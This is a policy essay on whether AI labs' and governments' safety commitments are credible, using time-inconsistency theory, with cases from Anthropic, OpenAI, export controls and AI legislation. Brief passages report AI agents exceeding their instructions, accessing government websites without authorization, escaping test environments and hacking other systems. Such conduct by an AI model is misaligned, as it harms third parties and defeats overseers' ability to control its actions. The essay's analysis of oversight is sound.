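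There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its judgments were becoming harder to check. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Repealing the pause removes the pressure that Karnofsky described, but letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would also remove it.

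Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people had relied on the pledge, which matters because the 1977 argument applies only to promises that people act on. Anthropic's chief executive similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice. But a company that changes course because of genuinely new information also disappoints people who relied on it. Their reliance shows that the pledge had value and that abandoning it did harm, but not that Anthropic would have abandoned it if nothing had changed.

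Rivalry and news are probably enough to explain why Anthropic wanted a different policy, but the 1977 argument helps explain why the old one offered so little protection. By 2026 Anthropic had already hired people and built trust, and it could still decide for itself whether its reasons for changing the policy were good enough. The RSP lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would have given people time to respond.

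### OpenAI's framework and pauses

OpenAI has a similar policy called the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective". These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can also reject recommendations from its safety staff, with oversight by a committee of the board. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

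The framework was nevertheless tested in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, on the models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

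This is the clearest case of a lab doing what its published rule required, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the line. But other OpenAI models had recently been involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Although OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the attack, such an attack makes continuing look more dangerous. In the example, if the cost of continuing rises from 18 to more than 30, the lab wants to pause even without a pledge. The August pause is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI would follow the framework after a less alarming warning. OpenAI was also already rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

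Two further decisions relied more on discretion. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. On September 28 it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Holding it back was costly and may have been wise, but it did not oblige OpenAI to do the same next time. Also on September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before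 continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and announced work on a framework to codify this.

Pauses are rare, so they reveal little about ordinary promises. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies, starting in July 2023, provide a broader record. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. For the promise to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have protected their weights without publishing how, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But outsiders cannot tell whether it did, so reputation does little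 to enforce the promise.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company will review its progress in January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

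This delay appears to have been discretionary. Amodei presented it as voluntary and did not say that the RSP required it. Appendix A of version 3.0 would require a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead, but he wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay does not bind Anthropic in future, although Amodei hopes to formalize such steps over time. Version 3.1 of the RSP had already clarified that the company was free to pause whenever it thought fit. That freedom lets Anthropic be careful if it wants to, but would not stop it from going ahead if its incentives changed.

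The delay provides some evidence about those incentives. Anthropic was willing to lose six weeks without a public scare forcing it to, which makes this a better test of its intentions than a pause after an accident. It may have given up less than it seemed. Its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, although rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption were also circulating. A few hours later, OpenAI wrote that it had taken a similar step with its own next model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). If rivals slow down too, each company loses less by pausing.

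One part of the announcement is closer to a rule. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. A fixed period is easier to check than a promise to be careful, but the company calls the wait experimental and decides for itself which models count.

### How a lab could bind itself

A lab could give trustees power over its pledge, much as Rogoff's government delegates to a conservative central banker. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, the board must consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its consent. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. Giving the trust a veto over policy changes would bind the company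 more tightly. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts would still apply if the company could replace the trustees or take back their powers.

Outside reviewers can expose a breach. The RSP bars them from having a financial interest in Anthropic and lets them publish their concerns, subject to confidentiality, but it requires a review only when a risk report covers highly capable models and omits important information. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic went further in September 2026 and gave outside evaluators permanent access. Reviewers cannot stop a model, but they make it harder to quietly judge it to be below a threshold.

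A forfeitable bond would add a penalty. The lab would deposit money with an independent body and lose the deposit if it continued past the threshold. In the example, a bond worth slightly more than 12 would protect the pledge when pausing costs 30. A bond worth 20 would also protect it then, but if rivals pushed the cost of pausing to 50, the lab would give up the bond and continue. An outsider would have to decide when the lab had forfeited the bond. The bond would also have to be enormous for a company like Anthropic, whose stock market debut raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

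Advance notice of changes would be less burdensome for developers. With six months' notice, employees could leave and governments could act before a weaker policy took effect. But an employee who had already spent years at the company because of the old policy could not get them back.

### Models of AI races

These devices bind one lab, and Anthropic's case for the rewrite was that one lab's restraint may not help. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a way to examine that claim. In their model, each of n teams chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Skill varies randomly between 0 and μ, so a low μ means that cutting corners matters more than talent. If nobody knows any team's skill, and each team cares only about winning safely, then every team chooses

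s = μ/n

as long as μ is no greater than n. With two teams and a μ of 1, both choose 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With three teams, two-thirds do.

Under the same equations, if one of two teams binds itself to full safety, the other has a slower rival, so it can be more careful and raises its own s to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. The committed team's chance of winning safely rises from 25 to 33 percent, so it gains from its commitment even though the other team makes none.

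But once the other team has chosen 0.82, the first team would do better to cut its safety to about 0.70, which would raise its chance of winning safely to 43 percent. The pledge is therefore time-inconsistent. A rival that foresees the cut will not relax, so the pledge works only if the first team cannot abandon it.

The result depends on μ. If μ is 0.2, binding itself lowers the committed team's chance of winning safely from 5 to about 3 percent, but cuts the risk of disaster from 90 to 15 percent. A team that cared only about its own success would refuse to bind itself, even though doing so would make the world much safer. A lone pledge would make the world less safe, as Anthropic feared, only under other conditions, such as if rivals were far more reckless from the start and stayed that way, or if a lab that fell behind lost its ability to do useful safety research, a possibility the model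 leaves out.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's skill. A lab that wants to prove its restraint may therefore do better to let reviewers publish details of its safeguards than of its models' abilities. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which developers can choose to make a binding agreement to act safely. These agreements benefited society when other developers or a government punished those who broke them.

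## Government promises and threats on AI, 2023 to December 2026

A government can make a lab's pledge more credible by threatening to punish a breach, but it may not want to carry out the threat when the time comes. Its promises to leave investors alone, or to keep refusing to sell to a rival, can fail for the same reason.

### Threats to regulate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator threatens to withdraw an AI model if its developer behaves unsafely. The unsafe conduct would do the public 20 units of harm, and a believed threat would prevent it. If the developer misbehaves anyway, withdrawing the model prevents a further 5 units of harm but disrupts everyone who depends on it. When the developer is small and the disruption does 2 units of harm, withdrawal leaves the public better off by 3. Once hospitals and businesses have built their work around the model, the disruption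 does 15 units of harm and withdrawal would leave the public worse off by 10, so the regulator backs down. These customers have the same effect as the houses on the flood plain. A fine is more credible because it causes less disruption, but a developer will pay it if breaking the rule is worth more.

The clearest American reversal followed a change of president. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This was not time inconsistency in the strict sense, because the new president had different goals. But Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, so developers could anticipate it. Kydland and Prescott noted that a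 change of administration immediately alters people's expectations of policy, and people have little reason to expect an order to last when any successor can revoke it.

The same administration later changed direction in response to new information. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), agencies then had until August 1 to set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Trump administration loosened its policy and then tightened it as the evidence changed, whereas the government in the inflation example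 always departs from its plan in the same direction.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to undo, because amending it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, but the EU still delayed part of it. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025 several dozen European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a spokesman for the European Commission ruled one out. In November the Commission proposed a delay, and the requirements now start in December 2027 for most of these systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

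The Commission's reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Lobbying probably mattered too, and the 1977 argument may explain part of the problem. A company that expects a postponement has little reason to prepare, and the more companies are unprepared, the harder it is to insist on the original date. We cannot tell from the delay alone how many companies waited for this reason. The Commission had first proposed a contingent rule under which the duties would start once the standards were available, and no later than a final deadline. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to check, but they can move those dates again.

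The timetable for the Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, did not change. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

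The Commission risks little by opening an investigation. The harder decision will come if it finds a serious breach and must choose whether to restrict models that European businesses rely on. Leniency would not prove that the threat was empty, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

### Promises of restraint

In the second kind of case, the government promises not to act. In Kydland and Prescott's example, some politicians in the 1970s wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, arguing that this could not affect investments already made. Kydland and Prescott agreed. But companies deciding whether to look for more oil would expect the government to reason the same way next time, so they would invest less and there would be less oil.

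Suppose a well costs 100 to drill and is equally likely to produce oil worth 180 or 60. The average value is 120, so a company drills. If the company expects price controls to cap the better result at 110, the average falls to 85 and it doesn't drill. The government can therefore lose the oil without ever imposing controls, because it can't rule them out.

AI developers also spend heavily before they know what they will earn. Once they have built data centres and trained models, a government might tax the profits heavily or demand the use of the models on its own terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the nearest case so far. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, with a usage policy that limited what the military could do with Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances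 that this would not include autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) recounts that the company declined to allow unrestricted use. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors.

By then Anthropic had already put Claude on classified networks. Accepting limits on Claude's use had helped the Pentagon obtain the model, but now that it had the model, keeping those limits only constrained it. A supplier that foresaw this would have asked for stronger protection or declined to sell.

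But the Pentagon's aims had also changed. In January 2026 it had adopted a policy of seeking "any lawful use" terms from AI suppliers generally, which suggests it would have wanted the limits removed even if no supplier's decisions had depended on what it expected the Pentagon to demand later. The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Changed aims and political hostility probably explain more of this dispute than time inconsistency does.

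The dispute also did not deter investors from Anthropic's later stock market debut. They may have thought the government unlikely to go further, or expected profits large enough to justify the risk. The effect that Kydland and Prescott predicted is more likely to appear among military suppliers. A developer that has watched the dispute may not ask for limits on use because it doubts that they would last.

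The oil example also assumes that society wants more investment. If developers are racing to build systems they cannot control, some fear of regulation is useful. A government would then want developers to believe both its promise not to seize the rewards of careful work and its threat to stop careless work. If it uses its powers against a company for some other reason, the promise becomes harder to believe, and the threat may look arbitrary too.

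### Export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A promise to keep such controls matters because other governments and companies plan around it. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment used to produce chips, gave up sales when they imposed their own controls in 2023. The United States may then gain by selling its own chips after all, or by offering to relax its controls in return for something else. Allies that foresee this will be slower to join future controls.

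Since 2025 the United States has changed course several times:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will rescind the Biden rule, two days before companies had to comply |
| July 2025 | Nvidia reports assurances that it will receive H20 licences |
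| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent |

The change of administration explains the May decision but not the reversal on the H20, which the new administration itself restricted in April and released in July. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in early April, and American officials linked the release of the H20 to the trade talks that followed. That fits the 1977 argument fairly well, since the controls had become something to trade. Lobbying is also a plausible explanation, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the July announcement. The revenue share added another temptation to permit sales, because the government now earns money from each one.

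The administration also argued in its defence that strict controls were never the best plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China some chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. If Chinese companies are certain they cannot buy American chips, they have more reason to make their own. In the two-period model, this is an effect of expected policy on earlier decisions, and here it makes a believable ban less attractive. Whether it outweighs the benefit of denying China the chips is disputed. But frequent reversals serve neither strategy well, because Chinese companies that expect another reversal will still invest in domestic chips, and allies will still doubt that the controls will last.

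Amodei wants the United States to keep these controls in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports for this purpose. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. A president who wanted to trade the controls away would then need Congress not to object.

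### What state laws enforce

A law is harder to abandon than an executive order or a company policy, so it might provide the commitment device that the labs' pledges lack. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents, and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

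SB 53 turns a company's promise into a legal duty, but the company may lawfully weaken it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A lab that did not want to pause could therefore rewrite its framework and then continue. This is almost the reverse of Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay before new rules take effect, since people may learn of a change only after it has taken effect. A developer can also keep its bolder promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its RSP.

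New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers must publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like California's law, it lets developers revise their frameworks if they publish the changes with a justification.

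These laws make it riskier for a company to break a promise secretly. When promises were purely voluntary, as with the White House commitments, outsiders could not easily detect a secret breach. The laws do much less to stop a company from changing its promise openly. If the units in the earlier example stand for a real company's revenue, the penalties are also far smaller than the 12 units a lab saves by continuing.

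### The federal proposals of December 2026

A federal law could set requirements that companies cannot rewrite. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organizations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

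| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before each release | Yes |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where the regulator sits | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |

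The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That would make the approach harder to abandon, because a later president could drop an informal practice without asking Congress.

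None of the three regulators would be as independent as a typical central bank, since the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave its rulemaking power to a new under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Such posts can change hands quickly. In April 2026, according to the Daily Signal, the department dropped its plan to have Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lead CAISI and chose Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration. McCallum's objection to delegation applies here, because the government that is tempted to relax the rules also chooses the person who enforces them.

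A regulator may also be too weak to use the powers it has. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized an earlier framework for this. The framework required CAISI to evaluate models before release but did not let it block them, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A government could have abandoned that safeguard by leaving CAISI short of staff, without repealing anything.

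Other enforcers make this kind of retreat harder. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act also let state attorneys general share enforcement. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said this was so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability largely avoids the regulator's problem, because people harmed by a model still want compensation afterward. It works less well for a catastrophe whose cost exceeds everything the company owns.

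Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. He had earlier called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together. That would give companies more say over limits on their own growth than the SAFE AI Act would. His position is stronger on making the rules hard for a later government to undo. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. If Congress or a regulator later relaxed the federal rules, state laws and lawsuits would remain.

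Anthropic had seemed to want something weaker only weeks before. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it already was. A law that is hard to change protects weak rules as well as strong ones, and Hashim also worried that the bill would forestall stronger regulation. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

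Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI bill must survive the veto of a president who favours light regulation. If a bill did become law, a future president who supported it could also veto its repeal.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If the president signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, when the next presidential term starts. The lag gives companies some time to prepare and the government time to recruit evaluators, but it also lets opponents repeal or postpone the measures before anyone has experience of them, as happened to part of the EU's AI Act. Developers who expect that will prepare less. The delay Kydland and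 Prescott proposed would have applied to every change of rule, including repeal. A lag that applies only to the start of a law does not delay its repeal, although Congress could add a notice period for weakening it. A later Congress could still repeal the notice period, but would have to do so openly.

### The case for discretion

Rules are most dangerous when nobody knows what they should contain, and AI changes fast enough to make this a serious objection to them. Biden's order and SB 53 both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If developers learn to build a dangerous model with less computing power, it will fall outside such a rule until someone changes the number. An official with discretion could act the same day. The shift in Washington after Mythos was a response to something that few lawmakers could have written into a law in 2023.

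The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act try to allow for this. Jacobs says that the act "is built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Congress would fix the purpose and the penalties, and CAISI would set the technical limits, much as a government gives its central bank an inflation target but lets it choose interest rates. However, inflation is published every month, whereas there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. It is therefore harder to tell whether an AI regulator has changed a limit because of new evidence or because a company complained.

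A partial answer is to give officials more freedom where they are less tempted to abuse it. If the main temptation is to go easy on large companies, the regulator could be allowed to tighten a limit immediately but required to publish its reasons and wait several months before loosening one. But the Pentagon dispute suggests that officials may also be tempted to use emergency powers against a company they dislike. A halting order that expired after 60 days unless a court renewed it would let the government act quickly but require it to prove its case to an independent judge.
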